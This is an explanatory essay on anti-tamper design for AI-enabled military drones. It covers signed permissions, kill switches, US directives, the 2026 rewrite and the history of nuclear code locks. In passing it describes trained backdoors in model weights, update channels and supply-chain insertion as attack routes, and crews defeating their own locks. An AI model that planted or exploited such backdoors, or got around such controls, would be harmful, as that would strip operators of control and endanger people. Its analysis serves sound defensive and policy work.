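# Backdoors and Anti-Tamper Protection in Military AI Systems

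## How access and tamper protection are built into weapons that use AI

Armed forces and their suppliers (the companies or states that make and deliver weapons) can give a weapon features that let them control it later or that protect it from whoever gets hold of it. Some of these features are routes into the system, such as a code that unlocks it, a signal that disables it or a connection for maintenance. A route that the maker included on purpose is built-in access, and it is a backdoor if the maker hid it from the user or buyer. Other features, which engineers call anti-tamper, deter, delay, detect or respond to attempts to open, copy or alter the system.

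Weapons need tamper protection because they can leave their owners' hands. *Defense Acquisitions* (2004), an audit by the Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for the US Congress, listed the ways this happens: export, theft, loss in combat and damage on routine missions. In 1999, the Pentagon ordered the armed services to adopt anti-tamper techniques. Artificial intelligence has since added the trained model to what needs protecting. It has also weakened a control that owners relied on, the radio link through which a human steered the weapon and could call it off.

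### What makes a weapon autonomous

The US rule on autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), distinguishes them by what the human does. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets after activation with no further action by an operator. It counts as autonomous even if an operator is watching and can break off the attack. A weapon is semi-autonomous if its users intend it to attack only the targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. It may do much of the rest itself, including tracking, timing the shot and homing in. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

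The classification depends a good deal on the word "intend". A missile that locks on after launch still counts as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics make it likely that only the chosen target is in view when the seeker switches on. The same hardware could therefore fall into either class depending on how a crew uses it, which makes the label a poor guide to what a captor could make the weapon do.

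Weapons in use differ in how much they do without a human. The Bumblebee, an AI-equipped drone flying in Ukraine, can complete an attack alone once a human has chosen the target, according to Transformer's *What you need to know about autonomous weapons*. A strike on the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 is harder to classify. Russian operators sent a Molniya drone towards a particular petrol station, and its onboard software, trained to recognise objects such as propane tanks, chose the final aim point. The drone hit a building on the way and killed three civilians, according to a New York Times investigation recounted in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Because "propane tank" is a type of target and not a specific group, the drone would probably count as autonomous for the last stretch of its flight under the American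 definition.

States have no common definition of an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, and the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered an update to the American one within 90 days. *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, proposes that the new definition cover command software that selects targets and directs many drones, as well as the drones themselves. If the proposal is right, a headquarters server running that software needs the same tamper protection as the drones.

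### The parts that someone can reach

Ukrainian military intelligence has taken apart the V2U, a Russian attack drone. Militarnyi's *Unboxing the V2U AI Drone* describes a single satellite-navigation receiver, a modem with a SIM card from a Ukrainian mobile operator, and a mission computer built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin (a small, cheap AI processor). The software probably navigates by comparing camera images with terrain photographs that the crew loads beforehand. The Ukrainian outlet UNITED24 Media reports that operators can also take over and fly the V2U manually through the mobile network.

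Each part is open to a different kind of attack. An attacker can interfere with the sensors without any connection to the system, by putting a misleading object in front of the camera or sending false satellite signals to the receiver. The mission computer holds the flight and targeting software and the model weights, which are the numbers that make up a trained neural network. Anyone who copies the weights can run the network on another machine and retrain it. The weights can also contain a trained backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The command link carries orders to the weapon and video back, so an enemy can jam it, listen in, or try to impersonate the operator. The ground station stores passwords and keys, and it may control many weapons. The channel for updates and maintenance, which might be a cable port, a memory stick or a network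 connection, is the most powerful route for an attacker because new software can switch off every other protection.

A weapon's attack surface is the set of points where an attacker could try to get in. GAO's *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) cites the Pentagon's testing office, which considers any exchange of information a possible way in. Even a weapon with no internet connection takes in data from USB sticks and discs. GAO reviewed security tests of weapons under development between 2012 and 2017. The testers took control of systems with fairly simple tools and mostly went unnoticed, partly because of badly managed passwords and unencrypted communications.

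In *The Risk of Cyberattacks on Weapons Systems*, the security researcher Olejnik quotes a French military academy's finding that designers give weapons very few points of access and build them from unusual technologies. He still thinks that weapons almost certainly contain serious flaws, and that the hard part for an attacker is reaching them. He adds that an attacker could get around this by inserting a malicious component through the supply chain before delivery. GAO's results are consistent with this view, though makers may have fixed some of the flaws before the weapons entered service. GAO's tests did not single out weapons with AI, but the lesson about passwords and open links also applies to AI drones, which have radios, ports and software too, often cheap commercial ones.

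### Four threats

What a safeguard has to do depends on who has the weapon and what they want from it.

Someone who captures a weapon to study it may want to build their own version or learn how to defeat the original. They need only one specimen, even a broken one, and can keep it in a laboratory for months.

Someone who captures a weapon to fire it himself needs a working weapon and a way past any lock, perhaps within hours, and may not care how it works.

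An insider or rightful holder can misuse a weapon that was never captured. A soldier may fire without orders, or a buyer may use an exported weapon in a war the supplier opposes. These people already have the codes, training and spare parts.

An attacker may take over a weapon's controls without touching it. He sends it commands over a link or gets his own software into it while its owner still has it on the runway or in the air.

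A measure that works well against one of these threats may do nothing against another. A firing code hinders a captor who wants to use a missile immediately, but it does not stop an engineer from sawing the missile open. Encrypted memory hinders the engineer but not a disloyal crew member who has the password.

### Three families of safeguard

A lock keeps a weapon inert until someone gives permission to use it. The best-known examples are permissive action links, the code locks on nuclear weapons. A kill switch lets someone stop a weapon that is already working, either by sending a remote message that disables it or by withholding something it needs, such as a software update or a satellite connection. If nothing arrives, a locked weapon stays off, but one that depends on a stop message keeps working.

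The remaining family of protections, which includes most anti-tamper engineering, hides or destroys the contents. The Department of Defense divides this work into four steps: deter tampering, impede it so that it takes longer, detect it, and respond with some action or penalty. For a drone's mission computer, a reputation for yielding nothing might deter attempts, encrypted storage would impede them, and a sensor in the casing could detect that someone had opened it. The computer might then respond by erasing the decryption key, which would leave the model weights on the chip unreadable.

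GAO's 2004 audit gives two examples of the impeding step. Software encryption scrambles a program's instructions, and a thin opaque coating on a chip makes the chip hard to extract or dissect without wrecking it. Designers can layer the two. According to the audit, such techniques delay or discourage exploitation but do not prevent it, so their usefulness depends on how long the secret matters. A year's delay helps a lot with target-recognition software that its makers replace every few months, and much less with an airframe that will serve for thirty years.

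Deciding what to protect has been difficult. One programme manager told GAO that his system had 400 critical technologies, and an intelligence agency cut the list to about 50. In another case, two services used the same critical technology but only one protected it, so an enemy could have learned from the unprotected weapon how to beat both. Similarly, if a manufacturer installed the same neural network in several kinds of drone, an enemy could learn from an unprotected one how to beat the others.

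The responding step can also work against the owner. If a hard landing triggers the sensor meant to detect someone prising the case open, the drone erases itself even though its own crew still has it.

### Signed commands and a 24-hour permission

The military testers whose reports GAO reviewed gained access to weapon systems partly through unencrypted links. Encryption keeps eavesdroppers from reading a message, but a weapon must also verify who sent it, which it can do if the command is digitally signed.

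Digital signatures use a pair of keys, which are very large numbers. Headquarters keeps the secret key, and the drone carries the matching public key. To issue a permission, headquarters writes a message m and computes a signature s = Sign(secret key, m). The drone's computer then runs Verify(public key, m, s), which returns "true" only if someone made s with the secret key and nobody has altered m since. If the cryptography is sound, nobody can derive the secret key from the public key in any useful amount of time.

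A hypothetical drone might fly only with a signed permission valid for 24 hours. The message m contains the drone's serial number, a start time and an end time. The motors start only if the signature passes the test, the serial number matches, and the drone's clock reads a time between the start and end times. A permission that headquarters issues at 06:00 on Monday runs out at 06:00 on Tuesday.

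If the enemy captures the drone at 10:00 on Monday, the permission is still in its memory, so the captor can fly it for the next 20 hours. This is a false permission, meaning that a safeguard lets the wrong person use the system. From 06:00 on Tuesday the motors stay off, and the captor cannot sign a new permission because the memory holds only the public key. A captor with a workbench can still try to turn back the clock, delete the check from the software, or replace the public key with his own. The signature protects the drone from him only if anti-tamper measures block these attacks. Extracting the model weights does not require starting the motors, so the check does not prevent it.

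If the enemy jams the drone's radio from 08:00 on Monday to 08:00 on Wednesday without capturing it, Tuesday's permission never arrives. The drone can still fly for the first 22 hours of the jamming, but its own crew can't fly it for the remaining 26. This is a false denial, meaning that a safeguard stops the rightful user. The designers also have to decide what happens if the permission runs out in mid-air, when shutting the drone down would make it crash.

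A leaked secret key is worse than either error alone because it can cause both. A thief who has the key can sign a valid permission for every drone that carries the matching public key, and no test on board can tell his signature from the real one. If headquarters signs its stop orders with the same key, he can also ground the fleet. The remedy is to load a new public key into each drone through the update channel, which should not depend on the stolen key. Separate keys for separate units would limit the damage. None of this helps against a commander who signs an improper order, because his signature is genuine. The usual safeguard against that is to require signatures from two people.

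Shortening the 24-hour permission gives a captor less time to use the weapon but can lock out a jammed crew for longer. Suppose a permission is valid for V hours, jamming lasts J hours, and both the capture and the jamming begin just after a fresh permission arrives. The captor then gets V hours of use and, if V is shorter than J, the jammed crew loses J − V hours. With two days of jamming, a one-hour permission gives the captor one hour and the crew loses 47, while a 24-hour permission makes each figure 24. With a week-long permission, the crew loses no time but the captor gets seven days. When V is below J, the two figures add up to J, so each hour the designer takes from the captor is also lost to the crew. A crew far from the front, where capture is unlikely, would want a long permission, while a drone that lands behind enemy lines needs a short one.

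### What autonomy changes

Many remotely piloted drones need no lock of this kind because they stop working when they lose contact with the operator. CSIS describes this link as their shared critical weakness, since most of them fall out of the sky or drift off course once jamming, terrain or distance cuts it. A weapon that relies on an AI model in a data centre for each decision likewise stops functioning when the connection fails. This is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because drones of a kind already flying in Ukraine often run a small vision model on board to judge whether an object is a target and leave everything else to the cloud, according to Transformer.

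Jamming gave engineers a strong reason to build drones that can operate without a radio link. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine’s Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose neural network steers by camera, so that a drone can continue its mission with every radio and satellite-navigation signal blocked. But the jamming also blocks the owner's radio order to stop, so the owner cannot call off the drone while its signals are jammed.

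Some designers have gone further and left the radio out. The half-dozen or so drones that flew with the one in Zaporizhzhia gave off no radio traffic, and The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the aircraft had no antennas for remote control, so nobody in Russia could have called them back after launch. TechRadar reports that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, described another recovered drone that had only a camera and a computer. Autonomous drones can still keep a connection, as the V2U does with its mobile-phone link. Before the Zaporizhzhia findings came out, CSIS had judged that no one had yet fielded a drone with complete onboard autonomy, and that view may still hold because a human chose the petrol station. Whether or not the drones were fully autonomous,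 they could not receive a stop order without an antenna.

Autonomy also changes what a captor gains from a drone. When a pilot flies a drone remotely, the pilot decides what to hit, and the captor gets an airframe, a radio and perhaps some video. An autonomous drone carries the software that makes that decision. The modules from Zaporizhzhia were not encrypted, so Ukrainian investigators could read the stored terrain images and the code that set out which classes of object the drone would attack.

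This makes stop messages less useful and onboard limits more important. A signed permission still works, since the drone can check it at launch without a radio. Designers can also add a timer or a geographical boundary, and the Department of Defense expects something similar. If a weapon cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended, it must end the attack or ask the operator. When the link is down, it can only end the attack. Such limits need a clock and a position that the enemy cannot falsify, but satellite navigation is among the first things to fail near the front. Militarnyi took the V2U's single satellite receiver as a sign that its designers had largely given up on satellite navigation. A drone like that can locate its boundary only as well as its software can match a camera picture to a stored photograph of the ground.

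## The American rule that autonomous weapons must resist tampering

Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and rewrote in 2023, limits how long and over what area an autonomous weapon may attack. It also requires designers to give the weapon's hardware and software "appropriate" system safety, anti-tamper mechanisms and cybersecurity. How much is appropriate depends on what could happen if the weapon attacked something by mistake or if "unauthorized parties" interfered with it.

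The clause applies to both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, but not to unarmed drones. If a scout drone and an armed drone carried the same target-recognition network, the rule would cover only the armed one, although a captor could copy the network from either. Human Rights Watch (2023) also noted that the directive does not bind the CIA, which has been active in the use of armed drones.

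For details, the clause cites an instruction on cybersecurity and a military standard on system safety. The Pentagon's anti-tamper policy is a separate directive with a different purpose.

### From losing control to interference

The Department of Defense's 2012 text tied the required protection to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties". In 2023 the department replaced this phrase with "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system".

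The 2023 phrase is broader in most respects. An enemy who jams a drone until it crashes, or lures it away with a decoy, has interfered with it without controlling it. The 2012 anti-tamper clause mentioned only loss of control, but designers still had to consider such an enemy because the 2012 text required weapons to work against adversaries who adapt. The 2023 text also lists jamming, spoofing, decoys, cyberattacks and infiltration of the supply chain among the causes of failure.

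The new phrase covers capture less clearly. A soldier who picks up an intact enemy drone and launches it has gained control of it, as the 2012 wording described, but he may not be "interfering with the operation" of a drone that he is operating himself. Pentagon lawyers would probably say he is. They could also cite the clause's reference to unintended attacks, which the directive defines as force against anyone whom commanders did not intend as a target of US operations. That definition would cover a captor using the drone to fire at American troops.

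The revision also dropped a sentence about jamming. Under the 2012 text, a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle could get routine approval only if it would not choose new targets by itself after losing its communications. Under the 2023 text, the weapon goes to senior officials if it has any mode in which its users intend it to work autonomously. An honest designer would probably reach the same result under either text. But engineers can test the older requirement on a range by cutting the weapon's link, while the newer one depends on users' intentions.

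Another requirement makes tamper protection harder. Before a weapon enters service, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct bad behaviour. For weapons with AI, testers must also confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram the algorithms on new data. This is useful for a drone whose targets change their camouflage every month, but every weapon covered by these rules then needs an update channel, which is also the route that gives an attacker the most power. Designers must let the owner use that channel quickly while keeping everyone else out.

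### Who decides what is appropriate

The armed service building an autonomous weapon first chooses and tests its anti-tamper protection. Three senior officials then review most such weapons twice. Before formal development, the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must verify that the design, including its anti-tamper mechanisms, minimises the probability and consequences of failures. Before the weapon enters service, the under secretary for acquisition replaces the under secretary for research and engineering, and the three officials verify that the armed service has built in the protections and can monitor the weapon afterwards.

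The directive defines "minimises" as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. Officials therefore judge what level of risk is acceptable and what level of protection is appropriate, and the public text gives no number for either. The Congressional Research Service quotes a 2018 US government paper that calls "appropriate" "a flexible term" whose meaning can vary with the weapon and the circumstances. That paper was explaining a different part of the directive, the requirement for appropriate human judgment over the use of force. Flexibility is reasonable for tampering too, but it makes it hard to show that a designer has broken the rule.

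The 2012 text put one official, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, in charge of setting and enforcing anti-tamper standards for these weapons. The Pentagon has since split that office in two. In the 2023 text, the research under secretary oversees standards for testing, safety certification and reliability, with particular attention to interference by outsiders, but no one is explicitly responsible for enforcing anti-tamper standards.

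Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from review by senior officials, and so are autonomous weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks while an operator supervises. The anti-tamper clause still applies to these weapons, but compliance has to be checked through the ordinary purchasing process. Because a weapon's class depends on its intended use, two identical missiles could receive different levels of scrutiny.

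In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review at the request of the three officials who would otherwise carry it out. The waiver does not cover the clause on tampering, so a weapon rushed into service must still have appropriate protection, but none of the three has to confirm that it does. The 2012 text did not allow the legal review to be waived. The 2023 text drops that restriction, although another paragraph still requires the services to carry out legal reviews.

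Congress has added its own checks, summarised by the Congressional Research Service. The defence secretary must tell the defence committees of any change to the directive within 30 days and report each year until the end of 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The defence act for fiscal 2026 also requires that Congress be notified of waivers. The public learns much less, and DefenseScoop (2026) describes the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it has applied the directive to specific weapons. Human Rights Watch asked in 2023 for transparent reviews and limited use of waivers. Public information therefore does not show whether officials have ever sent a weapon back because its tamper protection was too weak.

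The closest public evidence concerns monitoring. For an October 2026 report, GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different military AI project out of more than 300. Three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their project after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). A service that isn't watching a weapon in the field is unlikely to notice interference with it. The finding is only suggestive, because the ten projects included surveillance and decision tools as well as weapons, some were at an early stage, and the survey asked about a separate set of AI guidelines.

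### The separate rule that protects secrets

The Department of Defense's general policy on tampering is Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), last amended in 2018. It defines anti-tamper as engineering meant to prevent or delay the exploitation of "critical program information", roughly the technology that gives an American weapon its advantage. The definition covers the risks that an enemy will develop countermeasures, that technology will pass to someone who should not have it, and that a system will be altered after reverse engineering.

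A programme first identifies its critical information, then estimates how much damage losing it would do and how exposed the weapon will be. It uses these estimates to write an anti-tamper plan, which sets out the protections, how evaluators will test them and, where needed, how the programme will manage its cryptographic keys. People independent of the programme evaluate the result. The Air Force, acting for the whole Department of Defense, writes the technical guidance, confirms that exported weapons meet the requirements, and compares plans across the services. That comparison is meant to catch the problem GAO described in 2004, when one service protected a technology that another left unprotected.

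These aims do not include stopping a captor from firing the weapon. The closest part of the definition is the alteration of a system, which would cover a captor who rewrites the software to accept his commands, but not one who launches the weapon unmodified while its permission is still valid.

A drone built from a commercial processor and a freely downloadable vision model might contain no critical program information. Directive 5200.47E would then require no anti-tamper protection, even if anyone who found the drone could launch it at a crowd. The same directive applies in full to a missile with a secret seeker, even when the missile is wrecked beyond repair, because an engineer could still learn from the seeker. Directive 3000.09's concern about unauthorized use hardly arises in that case, since nobody can fire the missile.

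The Pentagon has only loosely connected the two rules. Directive 3000.09 does not list 5200.47E among its references, but it does cite an instruction on protecting technology and programmes. A programme's anti-tamper plan is an appendix to its wider protection plan, so the paperwork of a large programme probably covers both rules. Still, a programme manager who finds no secrets to protect could reasonably conclude that he has no more anti-tamper work to do, even though Directive 3000.09 requires him to ask what an unauthorised person could do with the weapon.

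### The rewrite ordered in June 2026

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026 required the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS calls this the directive's first fixed revision cycle. The 2012 text already had to be reissued, cancelled or certified as current within five years, so the bigger change is that reviews will be more frequent.

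No updated directive appears to have become public by early December, three months after the deadline, so the 2023 text remains the latest public version. A newer, unpublished version may exist. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex on sensitive matters, and the duty to notify Congress of changes does not oblige the Pentagon to publish them. The new rule's requirements on tampering are therefore unknown, but the memorandum gives some indications.

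The update must ensure that the armed forces adopt AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". The memorandum defines the chain of command as the properly designated succession of people who exercise authority to accomplish a lawful objective. An engineer could read this as requiring authentication, so that a weapon obeys only commands signed by someone in that succession. The requirement could also mean that suppliers must leave decisions about use to commanders. The timing supports the second reading, because the order came during the Pentagon's dispute with the AI company Anthropic. The Associated Press reported that Anthropic wanted a contractual assurance that the military would not use its technology in fully autonomous weapons.

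Another passage explicitly covers suppliers. It requires the armed forces to ensure that no company or adversary can prevent the use of an AI system that troops depend on, disable or degrade it, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This goes further than Directive 3000.09, whose phrase "unauthorized parties" might not include a manufacturer with an agreed maintenance connection. If the Pentagon carried the passage into the new text, a kill switch controlled by the supplier would break the rule even if the buyer knew about it. But the memorandum lets agencies meet the requirement through "contractual clauses or other means". A contract can forbid a company to use a kill switch, but an intruder who breaks into the company's network could still use it.

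The memorandum also tells the armed forces to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. A week later, US senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask how the Pentagon would balance speed against the risk of manipulation by foreign adversaries. He worried that an adversary might trick a hastily fielded weapon into killing American troops or local civilians, so that the host country would restrict or withdraw American access to its bases. The adversary would only need to make the weapon fail in the wrong place, without learning its secrets or taking control of it. The 2023 wording on interference covers this kind of attack, which is a reason to keep that wording.

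The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for fiscal 2027 would write the existing senior review into law, according to Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. It would also require ways for operators to intervene and take manual control, a repository of failures and near misses, and records of the data and logic behind each choice of target. The House committee's version was less detailed and left more to the Pentagon. The Senate draft relies on the Pentagon's operational testing office to check that weapons still work against enemies who adapt, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

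The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September 2026 and wants it to have powers like those of an armed service. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of October 2027 for its first operations. The 2023 directive makes the services, Special Operations Command and the defence agencies responsible for designing anti-tamper protection, so the new command would need to be added to that list if it buys its own drones.

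### The UN principle and records of who gave the order

Outside the United States, the closest thing to a common rule comes from talks on autonomous weapons under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In 2019 the states in those talks adopted eleven guiding principles. Under one of these, states that develop or acquire autonomous weapons should consider physical security, safeguards against hacking and false data, and the risk that the weapons will spread or that terrorists will acquire them.

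The principle covers theft and reuse, which neither American directive addresses by name. It is also much weaker, because states need only "consider" these risks and the principles are not binding. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a single objection can block a stronger text. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2026 that states at the talks had considered political declarations and regulation, and that about 30 countries wanted a ban, which the United States did not support.

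Any treaty that required a human decision behind each attack would be hard to verify, because a drone flown by a pilot and one flying itself can look the same from the ground. *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention* (2013), by the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, proposes that states record what the operator saw and ordered in each attack. The state would keep the record secret but store a time-stamped hash of it, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the record. If inspectors later questioned an attack, the state would show them the record, and they would compute its hash again and check that it matches the stored one.

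Here the protection has to stop the weapon's rightful owner, who might want to invent a record of a human decision after an unlawful attack. The hash makes that difficult once the time stamp exists. But it cannot prove that the record was true when the state made it, so a state could still stage an order in advance. The Senate draft's records of target selection would serve a similar purpose inside the American forces, though Liang mentions no requirement that they resist alteration.

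The proposal suits weapons that a pilot steers over a radio link, because the ground station collects the evidence. A drone that flies without a radio and destroys itself on impact leaves only a launch record. Such a record for the drone that hit Zaporizhzhia could have shown that a person sent it towards a petrol station, but the drone selected its final aim point on board.

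## Code locks on nuclear weapons

The Pentagon lets each programme judge how much tamper protection an autonomous weapon needs. American officials set a much stricter standard for nuclear weapons more than sixty years ago. Its main component is the permissive action link, a lock that keeps a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. After decades of well-funded development, these locks are probably close to the best that a lock on a weapon can be.

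### Weapons on allied runways

During the 1950s the United States based nuclear weapons in Europe because keeping enough troops there to stop a Soviet armoured invasion was politically impossible. American law reserved the decision to use them for the president, but allied crews had some of them within reach. About 7,000 were with NATO commands when President Kennedy took up this problem, according to Anderson (2020) in *Nuclear Command and Control*, a chapter of a textbook on security engineering. Anderson quotes an account of an American inspection that found an aircraft in Germany loaded with nuclear weapons and ready to take off, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit. The only American control was an 18-year-old sentry with a carbine. The sentry said he would shoot the pilot if he tried to leave without permission, and Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist with the inspectors, told him to shoot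 the bomb instead.

Kennedy ordered the locks in June 1962. The order was titled "Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO", according to Interhack's *National Security Action Memorandum 160*, a transcription of the declassified copy.

Writers disagree about whom Kennedy most wanted the locks to stop. The computer scientist Steven Bellovin, who has collected the public record on the locks, argues in *The secret code is 00000000* (2004) that they were for weapons in allied hands and for weapons near the West German border, which Soviet-led forces might overrun in the first days of a war. Anderson thinks that Kennedy's science adviser worried most about an American officer acting alone, and that the government gave Congress a more comfortable explanation about foreigners. One weakness in Anderson's account is that he presents the order as a response to the Cuban missile crisis, which began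 four months later. But a declassified passage quoted in *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004) gives him some support. Its author expected the equipment to provide "further (and probably decisive) protection against individual psychotics" as well as to deter troops holding the weapons from using them without orders.

American generals opposed the locks. They feared that a faulty lock would leave them with a weapon that didn't work, and they resented the suggestion that the president couldn't trust them. They eventually accepted the locks because locked weapons could be kept closer to the front without the risk that Soviet troops would capture and use them.

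### What outsiders know about the lock

The lock designs are secret, so public accounts of them are partly informed guesses. Bellovin has never held a security clearance, and after years of research he concluded that he still knew nothing definite about how the locks work.

The code is the best-documented part of the lock. Early locks used three or four digits, and later ones six or twelve. A thief trying one code every ten seconds would get through all 10,000 four-digit codes in about 28 hours, while trying every twelve-digit code would take more than 300,000 years. Newer locks also limit the number of tries, and too many wrong guesses permanently disable the weapon. A thief who gets ten guesses at a six-digit code has a one in 100,000 chance of finding it.

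A thief would therefore do better to bypass the lock than to work out the code. This was difficult but possible with the early models, some of which carried false markings to confuse anyone without the manual. Designers responded by placing the lock deep inside the weapon and adding a covering that detects intrusion. According to Anderson, some weapons can destroy components they need to detonate, or make the plutonium core unusable, without producing a nuclear explosion.

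Bellovin considers two ways the code might control detonation. The lock might work switches that interrupt the high-voltage supply to the detonators, in which case a thief who got past the skin could try to bridge them. Or the weapon might hold its timing data or software only in encrypted form, with the code supplying the key, so that a thief could not get around the lock by bridging switches. Bellovin found no published evidence that designers had encrypted the timing of the explosives, and he thought doing so would be very difficult for some types of weapon.

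Encryption would also depend on the skin, because a code of twelve decimal digits has only about 40 bits. A fast computer with a copy of the encrypted data could try every combination in minutes.

The designers said they aimed to stop a thief from detonating the weapon without the code, even if the thief had its drawings and the skills of a national laboratory. As an example of the care this takes, Anderson describes a control device on airborne command posts that would blow itself up to protect its keys. Tests showed that chip fragments a millimetre across survived the blast, so programmers split each key into two parts and stored them more than a millimetre apart.

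A technician who unlocks one bomb to change its battery should not learn a code that opens the others. Headquarters can prevent this by keeping a master code K and calculating each weapon's own code as F(K, serial number), where F is a function that is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The technician receives only that weapon's code and cannot work out K from it. Anderson reports that American systems now get the same effect from public-key cryptography, which is also used to sign commands.

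### Strong and weak links

Nuclear weapons need separate protection against lightning, fire and plane crashes, which might send current to the detonators regardless of the code lock. According to the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, designers enclose the parts essential to detonation in a barrier that keeps out stray electricity. Current can enter only through two switches called strong links, each of which closes only when it receives its own long pattern of electrical pulses. A human must enter the pattern for one of them, and the weapon may not store it. The pattern for the other usually comes from sensors that confirm the warhead is following its expected flight path.

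A strong enough fire would eventually destroy both the barrier and the strong links. Designers therefore place weak links inside the barrier. These are components that the weapon needs to detonate, but they fail at lower temperatures or stresses than the strong links. By the time a strong link fails, the weapon can no longer detonate.

The pulse pattern is not secret, because it only has to differ from anything an accident could plausibly produce. A thief who knew the pattern could send it, so the weapon also needs a code lock.

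American rules allow at most a one-in-a-million chance of nuclear detonation per accident. Two strong links that each fail in one accident in a thousand will both fail in one in a million, but only if their failures are independent. People who check each other's work are often not independent. Anderson describes how, in 2007, an Air Force crew mistakenly flew six live nuclear missiles from North Dakota to Louisiana, and for 36 hours nobody knew where the warheads were. Several people in succession should have caught the error, but each skipped the check or relied on somebody else's.

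### Always and never

An American nuclear weapon must always detonate when the president orders it and never at any other time. Safety engineers call this the always/never problem, a trade-off between false denial and false permission. The Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2026), the current rule for the laboratories and factories that make the warheads, requires protection against both failures and a written record of the trade-offs.

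Any lock makes false denials more likely, because codes get lost, messages fail to arrive and electronics break. It also gives the enemy something to attack. The Department of Energy (2010) restricted access to some details of the locks because they could help an enemy set off a weapon or keep its owners from using it. The 2026 order adds checks for malicious components that a supplier might slip into the weapon.

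From the late 1970s, American planners worried that a Soviet strike on Washington would kill everyone who could release the codes and leave the arsenal intact but useless. Giving every commander the codes would have solved this at the price of more false permissions. Secret sharing, which George Blakley and Adi Shamir invented independently in 1979, offers a compromise. Suppose the unlock code is 7. Headquarters hides it as the starting point of the line y = 7 + 3x and gives three officers one point each: 10 at x = 1, 13 at x = 2 and 16 at x = 3. Any two officers can draw the line and read off 7. One officer alone can draw a line through his point to any starting value, so he learns nothing useful. (Real schemes use much larger numbers and calculate with remainders, so that a single point reveals nothing at all.)

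The requirement that nuclear weapons always work when authorized is hardest to meet on submarines. Radio signals that can reach a deeply submerged submarine carry about one bit a minute, so a twelve-digit code would take some 40 minutes to arrive, and a compact 512-bit digital signature would take more than eight hours. The US Navy relied on procedures and on requiring several crew members to agree, and its missile submarines had a coded control system only by 1997.

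Britain relied on its officers instead of code locks for longer than the United States did. Its government feared that, under the American approach, a submarine commander could be unable to arm his missiles if the people with the codes were dead. British submarines therefore carry the arming material in safes under the officers' control, with a letter from the prime minister on when to use the weapons. This nearly eliminates that risk, but only the crew's discipline prevents unauthorized use.

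One person's refusal can be enough to prevent a nuclear launch. During the Cuban missile crisis, the captain of the Soviet submarine B-59 believed that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo at the American ships above him. The rules required three officers to agree, and one of them, Vasily Arkhipov, refused.

### The eight zeros

Minuteman missiles stood in silos in the United States, where allies and invading armies were not the concern. The code lock in their launch system was meant to stop a launch crew from firing without orders. Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, made the story of these locks public. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark*, Blair (2004) described asking Robert McNamara, defence secretary under Kennedy and Johnson, what he had believed about them at the time. Blair maintained that until 1977 the code was eight zeros and every crew knew it.

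In a document for Congress, the Air Force denied that crews had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch a Minuteman missile. Blair (2015) disputed this using the Air Force's own documents. According to a 1973 manual for crews, the code switches would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist had no step for entering any other code, which suggests that the zeros were not just a resting position. A 1978 checklist included such a step.

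Blair's best evidence is a declassified history by Strategic Air Command, the Air Force command that ran the missiles. According to the history, the command changed the equipment in 1977 so that one crew member could sleep on duty while the other kept watch, and to do this safely it had to remove the enabling code from the launch control centre. Before the change, the crew had the code in the centre with them, so the lock could not have stopped them whatever the digits were. Blair appears to be right, and the Air Force's denial does not address this point.

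Bellovin notes that, contrary to the popular story, the zeros belonged to a control on the missile, not to a permissive action link, which sits inside the warhead's protective barrier. The story is therefore not evidence that the locks in Europe were bad, but it does show how owners treat a lock that they think could stop a weapon from working when ordered. Blair (2014), reviewing Eric Schlosser's history of nuclear accidents, endorsed its finding that the demand for readily usable weapons overrode safety concerns.

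The crews' other safeguard was also weak. It required two officers to turn keys several metres apart within seconds of each other, but Bellovin (2025) reports in *When your security is too secure* that crews found one person could turn both keys by tying a string to a spoon fastened to one of them.

Strategic Air Command accepted a working code when it wanted smaller crews, just as the generals in Europe had accepted locks when they wanted to move weapons forward. A drone unit that gets nothing in return for accepting a lock will also have a reason to defeat it, perhaps by issuing itself permissions that never expire.

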